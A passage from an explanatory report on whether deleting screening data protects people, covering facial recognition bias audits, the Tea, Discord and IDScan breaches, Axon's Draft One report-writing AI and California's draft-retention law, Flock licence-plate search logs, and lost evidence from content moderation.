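Near-threshold storage would affect innocent people in the crowd unequally. At a threshold of 40, the software falsely matched Black women about 40 times as often as white women, so a policy meant to detect bias would put the faces of innocent Black women into police storage far more often than anyone else's. A short retention period and a ban on any other use would reduce the harm but leave this disparity in place.

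Group totals can't be used to detect misses, but they would resolve the dispute over London's false alerts. The force would need only an estimate of the share of passers-by who were Black, and it wouldn't need software to get one. If an observer with a clicker recorded the apparent ethnicity of 400 randomly chosen passers-by, the estimate would normally be within about five percentage points of the true share, which is precise enough to distinguish a crowd that is 13.5% Black from one that is 30% or 50% Black. Because crowds differ, the force would have to spread the counts over many deployments. The counts would involve no names or templates and would probably cost less than one day's deployment.

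A force can combine these methods, for example by using an occasional near-threshold check to show whether its seeded tests had overestimated how often the system recognises real suspects. These methods do not require a force to keep all its non-matches. Keeping them all would not replace the seeded tests, because a person whose face the camera never captured leaves no template to search again. The National Physical Laboratory could count such misses only because a barcode scanner had recorded each volunteer's walk past the camera.

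### Characteristics that nobody recorded

An organisation that avoids collecting sensitive data protects people's privacy but makes discrimination against them harder to detect, a dilemma known as the privacy-bias trade-off. An operator that deletes templates has an easier problem, because it already creates them and can change how long it keeps them.

Essex Police say they lack demographic data on their watchlists because officers choose people for crime and intelligence reasons, not personal characteristics. That reasonably describes the force's intentions, but a list can over-represent some groups without anyone intending it, and the force would need the figures to find out. The privacy trade-off is small here, since the police already hold custody records with ethnicity for many of these people and could publish percentages without naming anyone.

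The police can judge the ethnicity and gender of passers-by only from their appearance. The laboratory's volunteers stated their own, while British Transport Police record the perceived race of people who set off alerts. Self-reported and perceived race will sometimes differ, especially for people of mixed heritage. Software that guesses race would count many more passers-by than an observer with a clicker, but it would apply a sensitive label to everyone in the street, and its error rates might differ between groups. Small groups can also be left out of the analysis. The laboratory had 24 volunteers in its "Mixed and Other" category and published no separate error rates for them.

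Some characteristics are not visible, or people may have good reasons not to disclose them. Jennings expects the software to be less reliable for people who have changed their gender presentation since the police took their photograph, and for people whose faces have changed through injury, surgery or a genetic condition. The published comparisons cover only age, sex and ethnicity, so they provide no error rates for either group. To calculate these rates from ordinary deployments, the police would have to record which passers-by were transgender or had a facial disfigurement, and many of those people would probably consider that worse than an occasional false alert. A seeded test could instead recruit volunteers and photograph them before and after a change in appearance, or use older pictures they supplied. To produce a meaningful result, it would need enough volunteers who trusted the researchers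 with this information.

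## Whether deletion prevents the harms it is meant to prevent

The main argument for deletion is that nobody can steal or sell data that no longer exists. How much this protects people depends on how long the operator keeps the data before deleting it, and on whether the deletion happens on time. Thefts from companies that check identity documents provide evidence on both points.

### How much a thief can take

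If an operator deletes every record after a fixed period, the amount it has in store stays roughly constant:

records in store ≈ records per day × retention period in days

The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3 million faces in a year, or about 8,200 a day. If the force kept every face for 30 days, it would hold about 247,000 at any time, and someone who broke in once could copy them all. If it kept them for a year, it would hold more than 3 million. If it kept only the faces that came close to triggering an alert, it would hold perhaps 500, assuming London's cameras produced near-threshold cases at the rate estimated for Essex, adjusted for London's longer watchlist.

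The formula counts records but doesn't measure how much harm each one could cause. A stolen driving licence includes a name, an address and a date of birth. A face in police footage has no name attached, though a thief with facial recognition software might be able to find one.

### Photographs that Tea had promised to delete

Tea is an app on which women anonymously review men they have dated. Early on, it required new users to send a selfie and an identity document so that only women could join. Its privacy policy promised to delete the selfies "immediately following the completion of the verification process", according to the R Street Institute's *Top app spills Tea—and user verification IDs*.

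In July 2025 an intruder got into an old storage system containing about 72,000 of Tea's images. About 13,000 were selfies and identity photographs from the verification process. They all dated from before February 2024, so Tea had kept them for at least 17 months after it was supposed to delete them. The anonymous poster who revealed the leak claimed that the storage had no password or other protection.

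Tea said in its *Update Regarding Cybersecurity Incident* that it had archived the images to meet "law enforcement requirements related to cyber-bullying prevention", but it did not say which law or agency required this. It also said that it had moved to a more secure system in February 2024 and left some old material behind.

Tea said at first that it had no evidence that anyone could link the photographs to particular users within the app. But some photographs showed a woman's driving licence, which identifies her without any such link. Tea later acknowledged in its *Notice of a Data Breach*, a letter to the people affected, that the verification images included some combination of names, dates of birth and licence or passport numbers.

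Deletion would have protected all 13,000 verification images, which Tea no longer needed to run the app. It would have done much less to protect the other 59,000 images, which came from posts, comments and direct messages that users expected the app to keep.

### Identity documents sent in to correct a mistake

The chat platform Discord also promised to delete the identity documents it used to check users' ages: "the scan of your ID is deleted upon verification" (Biometric Update, *Over-retention of age verification data has predictable result in Discord breach*). In October 2025 the company announced that an intruder might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

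Discord may have kept its promise for the ordinary checks. The photographs came from appeals, in which users whom the age check had wrongly judged to be too young could send in an identity document for review by staff at 5CA, an outside customer service company. Discord stressed in its *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the intruder had breached 5CA's systems and not its own, but this hardly matters to someone whose passport was in the files.

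If Discord had deleted each document as soon as staff settled the appeal, the thief could have taken only documents from appeals still in progress. Discord has not said how many of the 70,000 that would have been. The total is also disputed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

This case complicates both sides of the argument about retention, because an operator needs some evidence to correct a false positive, and here that evidence was much more sensitive than anything in the original check. After estimating someone's age from a face scan, an operator needs to keep only an age group, but after an appeal it may hold a copy of their passport. The extra risk falls on the people the system has already misjudged. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group,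 says in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) that age estimation is particularly unreliable for people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people with disabilities.

Discord has since stopped sending identity documents through its general customer service system and now uses specialist companies, which it says permanently delete the documents once they have confirmed a user's age group. For face scans, it requires the software to run entirely on the user's own device, so there is no copy on a server to delete.

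### 153 million driving licences

A much larger theft came to light in 2026. IDScan, a company in Louisiana, makes scanners that check identity documents for car rental desks, cannabis shops and entertainment venues. Staff mostly need to know whether the document is genuine and its holder is old enough. But by default, IDScan's systems also kept a high-resolution picture of both sides of the document.

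On 31 August 2026 the journalist Brian Krebs learned of a criminal service called Nexus, which was selling what it said were scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences (Krebs on Security, 2026). The sellers were giving away a scan of Krebs's own licence as a free sample. He searched for friends and relatives, with their permission, and compared the times on their scans with where they had been. His mother's scan was a few seconds apart from his, and they had both handed their licences to the same car rental clerk. IDScan soon confirmed the break-in.

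Some of the stolen scans included infrared and ultraviolet images, which show a licence's hidden security features and could help forgers produce copies that pass automatic checks. The scans also show where people were and when, including one man's visit to a cannabis shop in Las Vegas. Larry Baldwin, a security researcher who found his own licence for sale, worried about people who have fled domestic violence or entered witness protection, because they cannot change their faces enough to fool image-matching software.

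Nobody has established how many people the theft affected. IDScan's preliminary estimate was 13 to 15 million (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Many people will have had their licences scanned more than once, but 153 million licences would mean more than ten scans per person. Krebs's search also casts doubt on IDScan's estimate. He asked more than a dozen people and found nine of them on Nexus. If the thieves had data on only 15 million of the roughly 380 million people in the two countries, he should have expected to find one at most. This is suggestive at best, because his friends and relatives are not a random sample and some had rented cars together. IDScan did not say how it had reached its estimate, or whether it had logs that would show what the thieves took.

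### Deletion against a thief who stays

The formula for records in store assumes that a thief copies everything once and leaves. IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* dates the intrusion from 4 April to 2 September 2026, or 151 days. A thief who stays that long can copy new records every day before the operator deletes them:

records stolen ≈ records per day × (retention period + length of intrusion)

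Krebs saw the number of licences on Nexus grow by nearly 400,000 in 24 hours. If that was a typical day, different retention periods would have had these effects:

| Retention period | Licences stolen in a single copy | Licences stolen over 151 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | about 130,000 | about 60 million |
| 30 days | 12 million | about 72 million |
| 1 year | 146 million | about 206 million |

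Deleting the data after eight hours instead of a year reduces the loss about a thousandfold if a thief copies the data once, and by a factor of about three and a half if the thief copies it repeatedly. The thief would have to copy it at least every eight hours, but software can do that easily.

How much deletion would have helped at IDScan depends on when the thieves got in. If licences arrived at 400,000 a day, then on the company's dates about 60 million of the 153 million arrived during the intrusion and about 93 million were already stored. A 30-day deletion rule would have left only 12 million of those 93 million for the thieves to copy. But the sellers said they had been copying new data "for over a year". At the same rate, 153 million licences would take about 383 days to collect, so on the sellers' account there may have been almost no backlog, and a 30-day rule would have protected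 very few licences. Both estimates are weak because the daily rate comes from one day's growth, and the sellers may have added their stolen data in batches.

Individual cases don't settle the question either. Krebs's licence was scanned in June 2025. If the thieves gained access in April 2026, IDScan had stored his scan for at least nine months, and a 90-day rule would have protected him. If they already had access in June 2025, they could have copied it the same day. Zach Edwards, the researcher, visited the cannabis shop in August 2026, when the thieves had access by either account. Only deleting his scan very soon afterwards, or never storing it, could have helped him.

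Not storing the scan is much better than storing it briefly. A thief who controls the system might still intercept scans as they pass through, but could not steal earlier ones.

### Who chooses the retention period

IDScan's customers could have chosen to store less. The company's help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?* describes one setting that collects nothing and others that automatically delete records after eight hours to a year. But new accounts start with "Collect all" and no automatic deletion. In December Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026) reported that customers on the cheapest plan could not change the retention setting. The help page lists automatic deletion on every plan, so the company may have changed the product or the page. Keeping only anonymised data still requires a more expensive plan.

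The one exception to the defaults is that IDScan's software automatically deletes images of American military identity cards unless a customer turns this off. Federal law restricts the copying of these cards, and the company was evidently able to make deletion the default when it had a legal reason to do so.

The law often requires businesses to scan ordinary licences without regulating what happens to the images. Craig Keefner, an industry analyst, gives the example of Illinois, which requires cannabis shops to scan every customer's identity document but sets no retention period for the image. Texas requires companies to destroy biometric identifiers within a year, but this rule covers facial measurements, not photographs of licences. On 23 November, a bipartisan group of senators and representatives wrote to IDScan and four competitors, urging them to collect, keep and share less personal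 data.

Operators may also keep data because they think investigators will want it, which is the reason Tea gave. Biometric Update notes that the final report of Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, published in September 2025, criticised the over-retention of data. Biometric Update adds that none of the authorities behind the age-check rules in Britain and elsewhere had required or recommended storing identity documents. A company that guesses what investigators might ask for will probably keep too much, because an unnecessary archive is easier to explain than a missing file, unless the archive is stolen.

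### Why deletion is hard to check

Tea's users and outsiders reading its privacy policy had no way to know that the photographs still existed until somebody stole them. EFF says users likewise have to take Discord's new promises on trust, because the software is closed and audits are limited.

An operator may believe it has deleted a record when copies still exist. Its engineers may delete the record from the main database, but it remains in last week's backup and in a spreadsheet that somebody downloaded for a meeting. Destroying the encryption key makes an encrypted backup unreadable but does not affect the spreadsheet. Files can also remain in an old storage system, as happened at Tea, which improved security for new users but left the old files where they were, either by oversight or by choice.

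According to IDScan's help page, the software can automatically send the details of each scan to a customer's other systems. A car rental company could therefore set IDScan to delete everything after a day and still have the licence numbers in its own booking system. Administrators must also click "Save" after changing the settings, because the page says changes do not save automatically.

Derived data can outlast the original too. IDScan's software has an option to store a hash of the licence number instead of the number itself. The system can still recognise a returning licence, so a bar could delete every name and picture but keep a record of how often each customer visited. If these are plain hashes, a thief could probably recover many of the numbers by guessing, as with number plates.

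When a vendor does the scanning, the organisation that promises deletion may not be the one that has the data. IDScan listed Caesars Entertainment, a casino company, as a customer. Caesars told Krebs that it had not used the service since February 2025 and had never authorised IDScan to retain data from its accounts. IDScan told Caesars that the theft should not affect it. Caesars may well be right, but it could only confirm this by searching IDScan's servers or the thieves' collection. People whose licences are scanned know even less. Krebs initially suspected airport security, and he and several helpers had to do a good deal of work to identify the company that had scanned their licences. Most people could not have asked IDScan to delete their data because they had never heard of the company.

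An auditor can test deletion in much the same way as recognition. She could have a volunteer's licence scanned, wait until the retention period ends, and search for the scan in the main database, the backups and the systems of every vendor. Finding it would prove that deletion had failed, but a failed search would be weaker evidence that it had worked, because she can search only the places she knows about. Keefner's firm examined 26 vendors of identity-scanning equipment in September 2026 and found that ten published nothing about how long they kept images, so an auditor would not know what result to expect from those ten.

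### When the law stops deletion

In American civil cases, an operator that faces a lawsuit, or can reasonably expect one, has to preserve the relevant evidence even if its policy is to delete it. If the two sides disagree about what this covers, a judge can order the operator to keep particular records.

People who sue a company for keeping their data too long may need it to keep that data a little longer as evidence. IDScan faced several lawsuits within days of the news of its breach, according to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*. For someone suing IDScan, the stored scan of her licence could be the best proof that the company had her data at all. Deleting the scan would protect her from a second theft but weaken her case. A judge could reduce the conflict by ordering the company to preserve its retention settings, its access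 logs and a list of the people affected, while letting it delete the pictures.

A court order to stop deletion lets records accumulate beyond the usual retention period, as they would for a thief who stayed in the system and copied each day's records. Suppose a police force scanned 3 million faces a year and kept them all for 30 days, and a court suspended deletion for a year. The store would grow from about 247,000 faces to more than 3.2 million. The innocent people whose faces were kept would have no say, and most would never learn of the lawsuit.

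Immediate deletion withstands orders to preserve data better than deletion after 30 days. A promise to delete data after 30 days has the unstated condition that no court or regulator intervenes first. If the software erases templates within milliseconds, a judge who wanted them would have to make the operator start recording something it had never stored, which is a much bigger demand and presumably harder to justify.

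### No rate and no comparison group

The breaches at Tea, Discord and IDScan are known cases of data loss, so they can't show how often screening data leaks. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need to know how many operators stored such data in a given year and how many of them had it stolen. News reports cover only some of the thefts. IDScan learned of its intrusion after about five months, from outsiders including the FBI. If the thieves had used the licences quietly instead of advertising them, the company might still not know.

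There is no comparison group either. An operator that deletes everything immediately may suffer just as many break-ins, but it has no stolen licences to report and does not make the news. Having no licences to steal is a benefit of deletion, but news coverage cannot show whether such operators are also better at keeping intruders out. They may also be more careful companies in general. A fair study would compare operators of similar size and security that differed mainly in their retention periods.

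What can be calculated is the size of the loss once a theft occurs:

expected number of records stolen = chance of a theft × records taken in each theft

If an operator shortens its retention period from a year to 30 days, and each thief copies the data only once, a theft exposes about a twelfth as much data. The expected loss falls by the same proportion if the chance of a theft stays the same. That chance may also fall, because a smaller store is less worth stealing, but three thefts are too few to estimate by how much.

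All three cases concern identity documents and photographs, which are useful to fraudsters. The cases are weaker evidence about face templates or hiring filter scores, which a thief would find harder to sell. Breach notices also leave out misuse by people who already have access, such as an employee who looks up a neighbour.

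## Whether police records expose misuse when they are kept

A police officer can misuse authorised access to data, for example by looking up a neighbour. Deleting old data limits what the officer can find, but catching the officer requires a record of the search. Two American police products differ in the records they keep. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, writes police reports and discards its drafts, while Flock Safety's licence-plate network logs every search that officers run.

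### A draft that disappears

Draft One uses a variant of ChatGPT to turn the audio, but not the video, from an officer's body camera into a written account. The account has bracketed gaps where the officer is supposed to add observations. The officer corrects any mistakes, signs an acknowledgement that they reviewed the text, and pastes it into the official report. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window.

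In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on Axon's manuals and records from police agencies. It found that the product saved neither the first draft nor any later version. If a report says a man "made a threatening gesture", one of EFF's examples, and the video shows that he didn't, nobody can tell whether the software guessed at the gesture from the audio or the officer made it up. An officer who lied could therefore blame the software. Running Draft One on the same audio again would not settle the matter, because the second draft might differ from the first.

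Without the drafts, nobody can look for patterns across many reports either. A supervisor who had both versions could measure how much officers change and which of the software's mistakes they miss. An unchanged draft might have been accurate, but an officer who had not changed a word in 200 reports would be worth asking about. There is some reason to worry that officers submit reports unread, because Axon told one police department about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards against this at least three times.

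Axon's product manager for generative AI said at a roundtable that the company did not store Draft One's original draft of a report because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. American prosecutors have to give defendants evidence that could help them, and a draft that contradicts the signed report might qualify. The manager added that customers would not have to worry about "extra copies floating around". A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects officers to save every version of a report they type.

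The privacy argument against keeping extra copies is real but weak here, because the recording and the final report cover the same conversation. Deleting the draft mostly hides what the officer and the software each did, and little about the people in it. The comparison with a word processor is fair on responsibility, because the officer signs the whole report. But as EFF points out, a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a typed one.

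Draft One keeps a log of when an officer requested a draft, signed the acknowledgement or changed the settings. EFF found no feature for listing all the reports written with the software, and police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce such a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could, because it required a sentence about Draft One in each report and could search for those words. It found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When police in Frederick, Colorado, were struggling to answer a similar request from a journalist, a representative of Axon, the vendor, wrote, "We track which reports use Draft One internally", and exported the data for them.

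### What California requires

California responded with SB 524, a law that has applied since 1 January 2026. Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, a police agency that uses AI to write a report must keep the first draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the official report. The audit trail must identify who used the AI and which footage the report came from. The report must name the program, and the officer must sign it to confirm that the facts are true.

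While the bill was still in the legislature, EFF concluded that Draft One, as then designed, could not comply with it. A California agency therefore needs a version that saves the first draft, or has to save each draft itself before the officer starts editing.

Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association supported the law because too often "police narratives become the default truth," according to a California Senate press release. In the dispute over the threatening gesture, a defence lawyer could now ask for the first draft and check whether it contained the sentence. Keeping the draft does little harm to privacy because the agency keeps the official report for just as long.

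The law is narrower than the original bill. The bill first considered by the California Legislature (2025) would have required agencies to keep all drafts. The final version requires them to keep only the first, defined as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". If an officer dislikes that text and generates another, the agency doesn't have to keep the second. A lawyer who compares the first draft with the report will find differences, but cannot tell which came from the officer and which from the second AI draft. A version from the middle of 2025, summarised by BillTrack50 (2025), would also have required the audit trail to show who changed the report. The final law does not, so a sergeant could rewrite a paragraph without the audit trail recording it.

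Agencies also have no duty to compare the drafts with the reports or to publish anything about them. Defence lawyers have a reason to compare them in their own cases, but nobody has to do it for thousands of reports. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether officers have edited more carefully since January. The section lets vendors use the data to improve accuracy and reduce bias, so Axon may be able to study the question before the public can.

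Other places have tried simpler rules. EFF described a Utah bill that would require police to disclose the use of AI. Readers would then know that software wrote some of the report, but not which sentences. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refused to accept AI-assisted narratives, which avoids the question of authorship as long as officers admit to using the software.

### What Flock's logs revealed

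Flock's cameras record the number plate and other features of every passing vehicle. Police in 49 American states can search these records, often including those from far outside their own area. The German court accepted plate cameras only if the police promptly deleted the non-matches, but Flock has by default kept everything for 30 days. Its network is therefore a large test of keeping the records and controlling access to them.

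The main control on misuse is the log of searches. An entry published by Have I Been Flocked?, a website that collects these logs, has fields for the officer's name, the agency, the number of cameras searched, the period covered, the plate, the reason, the case number and the time. When an officer searches another department's cameras, that department can also have a record of the search. This has helped investigators, because other departments can release their logs even if the officer's own department refuses. WDRB, a television station in Kentucky, reported that a man named Sklar found police had repeatedly searched for his plate, and that journalists confirmed dozens of the searches through records from departments in other states.

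Journalists and campaigners have used public records requests to obtain millions of log entries. EFF found that an official in Johnson County, Texas, had searched 83,345 cameras with the note "had an abortion, search for female". In *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* (2025), EFF described searches whose only stated reason was "protest", though it accepted that some of them may have concerned real crimes. Techdirt reported EFF's finding that more than 80 agencies used derogatory or stereotyping terms for Romani people in their searches, often without naming any crime.

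Other records showed that at least eight police agencies in Washington State had shared their data directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), by researchers at the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights. By August 2026, the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, had collected more than 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse, according to Ingraham's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). These include officers stalking romantic partners, but also wrongful stops, which are a different kind of problem.

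These cases are good evidence that logs can expose misuse, but they don't show how much of it they expose. Many came to light because an officer typed a revealing reason. The officials who wrote "protest" or "had an abortion" may not have thought they were doing anything wrong, or may not have expected outsiders to read it. An officer stalking a former partner has a strong motive to enter a less revealing reason.

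### "idk"

On 7 May 2025, an officer in Goshen searched data from 82,413 cameras and entered "idk" ("I don't know") as the reason. In *The High Crime of “LMAO”*, Alajaji and Maass (2026) present this as part of a wider habit of treating the reason field as a joke. Other officers typed "LMAO", "lol" or random letters.

A vague reason for a search may do more damage to a log than a joke, because it looks normal and attracts less attention. The sheriff's department in Waukesha County, Wisconsin, logged over 6,700 searches with the single word "investigation", according to *Waukesha Sheriff Flock system data raises questions* (2025), published by a campaign against the cameras. Some of those searches may have solved serious crimes and others may have been personal, but nobody can tell which from the reason field.

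Late in 2025 Flock began steering officers towards choosing a reason for each search from a menu instead of typing their own. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports that many choose "other", and suggests that the menu may make an improper search look more legitimate. A menu makes it easier to count how many searches concern stolen cars, but it also removes the officers' own words, which had led to many of the discoveries of misuse. If the Texas official had used a menu, nobody might have noticed the entry.

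In August 2026 Flock announced larger changes, which will be mandatory by 1 January 2027. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Flock announces changes amid backlash over its license plate reader network* (2026), officers will have to enter a code from their department's records system that ties each search to a case. They can override this requirement in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. Software will look for abnormal search activity and lock the user out until the department investigates. Flock is also cutting the standard retention period for plate data from 30 days to seven.

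The case code is probably the most useful change to the log, because an auditor can open the case file and see whether the car has anything to do with it. An officer can still enter the code of a real but unrelated case, and only somebody who reads the file will notice. The software should be good at flagging an officer who searches for the same car every night, but much worse at flagging one who searches for a car once on a busy shift.

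Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, called the changes "window dressing" because officers would still decide whom to search for. Frommer wants them to get a warrant from a judge first. A log can deter misuse or help to punish it, but anyone reviewing the log does so after the officer has learned where the car has been.

A log can contain misleading entries even if nobody has falsified it. One entry from Brookfield, Missouri, shows a search of 257,806 cameras for an "ICE detainer", a request from the immigration authorities to hold someone. According to a note in the entry, a bug started the search on more cameras than the officer intended, and nobody viewed data from the extra ones. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the inflated number, so an auditor would still need the explanation.

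### Who reads the logs

Outsiders found much of this misuse, although the police had the logs all along. In East Lansing, Michigan, officers from elsewhere search the local department's data thousands of times a week, and the department does not vet each search, according to East Lansing Info.

The Atlanta police checked their own officers' searches of the Flock network after the mayor ordered an audit. By then, dozens of officers across Georgia had been fired or arrested over alleged misuse of the network, though Atlanta had announced no allegations against its own. Abusaid (2026), in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers*, reports that the audit covered 115,578 searches from 2026 and flagged about 79 for further review. The city stressed that a flagged search was not necessarily improper. In September the police chief expected investigators to finish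 within 60 days, and the department said it would now audit searches monthly.

The true number of improper searches could be higher or lower than 79. Some of the flagged searches may have been legitimate, and officers who gave plausible reasons for improper searches may not have been flagged. Reviews of facial recognition alerts have the same limitation.

The department could narrow the gap by choosing unflagged searches at random and comparing them with the case files. If it checked 300 and found no misuse, the rate among unflagged searches could still be as high as about 1%, or more than 1,100 searches. To be reasonably sure that the rate was no higher than the 0.07% already flagged, it would have to check about 4,400 and find no misuse. That is a lot of work, but far less than checking all 115,578. Even at 30 seconds per search, which is too short to read a case file, checking them all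 would take one person about 24 working weeks.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an outside regulator that can examine police records in Britain, audited five forces' use of facial recognition. It found "inconsistencies in data protection compliance", according to *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026). Emily Keaney, a deputy commissioner, said in August that there was some good practice but forces still needed to make significant improvements.

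The forces did better with live facial recognition than with retrospective facial recognition, in which officers compare a face from existing footage or a photograph with a police database. Staff may have been more careful with live deployments because these happen in public and forces publish detailed policies for them. An officer searching a database from a desk attracts much less attention.

Record-keeping was one of the weaknesses. The ICO wanted forces to have clear records of what personal information they used, where it came from, how they used it and who received it. It also wanted forces to make sure that pictures used in retrospective searches came from appropriate sources and were not kept longer than necessary. Forces therefore need to keep better records of what they do and, in some cases, keep fewer pictures. An auditor cannot easily find an improper search if the force never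 recorded where the picture came from.

The ICO's audits look at how a force manages data, so they might not catch an individual officer who searched for a neighbour. They do check whether anyone senior is responsible for the system and whether the force has tested it for bias, which readers cannot learn from Flock's published logs. The audits work best alongside journalists' reading of the logs, because a regulator can find that a log is missing and a journalist can find a suspicious entry in an existing one.

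### The British plan

The law that the British government promised in November 2026 would cover facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes powers and obligations for the organisations that use them, and an independent body to take over and expand existing oversight roles. The body would monitor compliance and enforce standards. In extreme cases, it could take action leading to a court injunction against a force's use of the technology, according to the Home Office's announcement. Independent testers would also have to check the systems for bias by age, gender and race.

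The Home Office's *Options assessment consultation on a new legal framework* shows that the consultation covered retention. But the November announcement contains neither retention periods nor a list of the logs that forces must keep. The legal code of practice, which the government will develop in consultation with the new regulator, would be an obvious place for both. In its *Response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO had asked for data protection law to remain central, so storage limitation should continue to apply in the meantime.

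William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had asked for the new body to have audit and inspection powers, and was pleased that the proposals included powers over compliance. But he wanted to know how meaningful oversight would work in practice, which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself, and whether the body would have enough money. The details should come with the Police Reform Bill.

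These details matter more than the threat of an injunction. A regulator has to show that a force broke the rules before a court will stop it. If each force can decide what to log, the one with the worst records may be the hardest to prove anything against. The code could require every force to log its staff's actions and keep those logs for a fixed period, separate from the much shorter period for keeping faces. British Transport Police already work roughly this way.

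### Records of officers and records of the public

The argument for deletion concerns the people a system screens, while most records that expose misuse describe the people who operate it. A force cannot always delete one kind of information and keep the other, because some records, such as Flock's logs, contain both. Have I Been Flocked? lets anyone type in a number plate and see whether it appears in the logs. Its home page lists totals of 243 million searches and about 4.7 million plates. Sklar could learn about the searches this way, but so could a curious neighbour who knew his plate. An entry that links a plate to "drug trafficking" could harm someone who has done nothing wrong.

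How much information about the public an auditor needs depends on the kind of misuse:

| What the auditor wants to know | Information about the officer | Information about the person searched for |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches unusually often, or at odd hours | Name or staff code, and times | None |
| Whether an officer keeps searching for the same car | Name or staff code, and times | A code in place of the plate |
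| Whether a search belonged to a real case | Reason and case number | The plate, to compare with the case file |
| What the officer learned | Time and scope of the search | The search results |
| Who wrote a false sentence in a report | Name of the officer who used the AI | The first draft |

Blacking out the plates protects the public but also removes information needed to spot misuse. In the Brookfield entry, the officer's name, the plate and the search filters all read "REDACTED", while the reason and case number remain. A reader can see that police searched for someone on behalf of the immigration authorities, but not whether one officer searched for the same car 40 times.

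The software could preserve that pattern by using a secret key to turn each plate into a code that is always the same for the same plate. Unlike with a plain hash, nobody without the key could work out the plate by guessing. Auditors could spot the 40 searches and ask whoever holds the key to identify the car. A driver who wanted to know whether police had searched for her could also ask the keyholder to check her plate, perhaps after a delay so that suspects could not use the service to discover an investigation. An independent regulator would be a better keyholder than the police, because the driver would otherwise have to trust the people she suspected.

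Separating the records is harder with Draft One, because the draft that shows what the software wrote also describes the person in the recording. An agency could remove the names for a study of how officers edit, but a court would need the original. The police already have the final report and usually the recording, so they learn little more about that person by keeping the draft.

The results of a plate search are the most sensitive item in the table, and Flock's shorter retention period will affect them most. Cutting it from 30 days to seven means the company stores about a quarter as much data on everyone's movements. But a week after an officer looks up a former partner's car, the log may still show the search, while the record of where the car had been will usually be gone. Flock will let departments keep data longer if it is evidence in a numbered case, so an investigator could preserve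 the results by opening a case within the week. A monthly audit like Atlanta's would often come too late for that. It could still show that the officer searched for the car, which may be enough to dismiss the officer, but not which of the former partner's journeys the officer saw.

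## What content moderation loses when removed material is deleted

A police force that deletes its non-matches usually keeps some record of the people it flagged, at least for a day. On social media platforms, flagged posts disappear and the rest stay online, where anyone can look for the ones the software should have caught. This reverses the verification bias, because outsiders can find a platform's false negatives but not its false positives.

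### From fingerprint to appeal

Suppose someone uploads a video of an air strike. The platform first compares a fingerprint of the file, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known material. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube set up a shared list for terrorist content, which held more than 300,000 hashes by July 2020, according to *Video Unavailable*, Human Rights Watch's 2020 study of lost evidence. A match can block the video before it appears. Shortening the video or slowing it down can get it past the list.

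If a video matches nothing, it goes to a classifier and perhaps a human reviewer, and the uploader can appeal if the platform removes it. YouTube removed 6.1 million videos in the first quarter of 2020. Software had flagged 93% of them, and YouTube removed half of those before any user saw them.

Removal hides a post from the public, but the platform normally keeps a copy for a while. In that quarter, Facebook restored 22,900 pieces of "terrorist propaganda" after appeals and another 199,200 without an appeal. It could restore them only because it still had copies. Once the copy is gone, a reviewer hearing an appeal has only the score, the category and perhaps a colleague's note.

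The companies were vague about when they delete the copy. Facebook told Human Rights Watch that the limit varied with the type of abuse, and YouTube once restored content two years after removing it. The hash may last longer than the copy at either company. A platform that deletes the video but keeps its hash will continue to block new uploads of it, even though nobody can check whether the first removal was right.

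### Missing evidence

Human Rights Watch checked the links to social media posts that it had cited in its own reports as evidence of abuses. Mnemonic, a non-profit organisation, made similar counts for its Syrian and Yemeni Archives, which save copies of such posts before they disappear. A team of citizen journalists and technologists had started the Syrian Archive in 2014, and it went on to work with lawyers and investigators from the International Criminal Court, as the book chapter *Opensource Justice* recounts. These were the results in the first half of 2020:

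| Collection | Items checked | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These shares overstate what the platforms removed, because some users will have deleted their own posts or made them private. They also leave out everything that disappeared before an archivist or researcher found it. A video that YouTube's software removed before anyone watched it leaves no broken link to count, so the true loss is unknown.

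Some of this material can serve as evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, largely on the basis of seven videos of killings posted on social media. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, found an unusually clear video of a 2015 air strike in Yemen that killed at least 55 civilians, by Amnesty International's count. The next day the video was gone from YouTube. Waters could not get it back from the company, but he later learned that Mnemonic had a copy.

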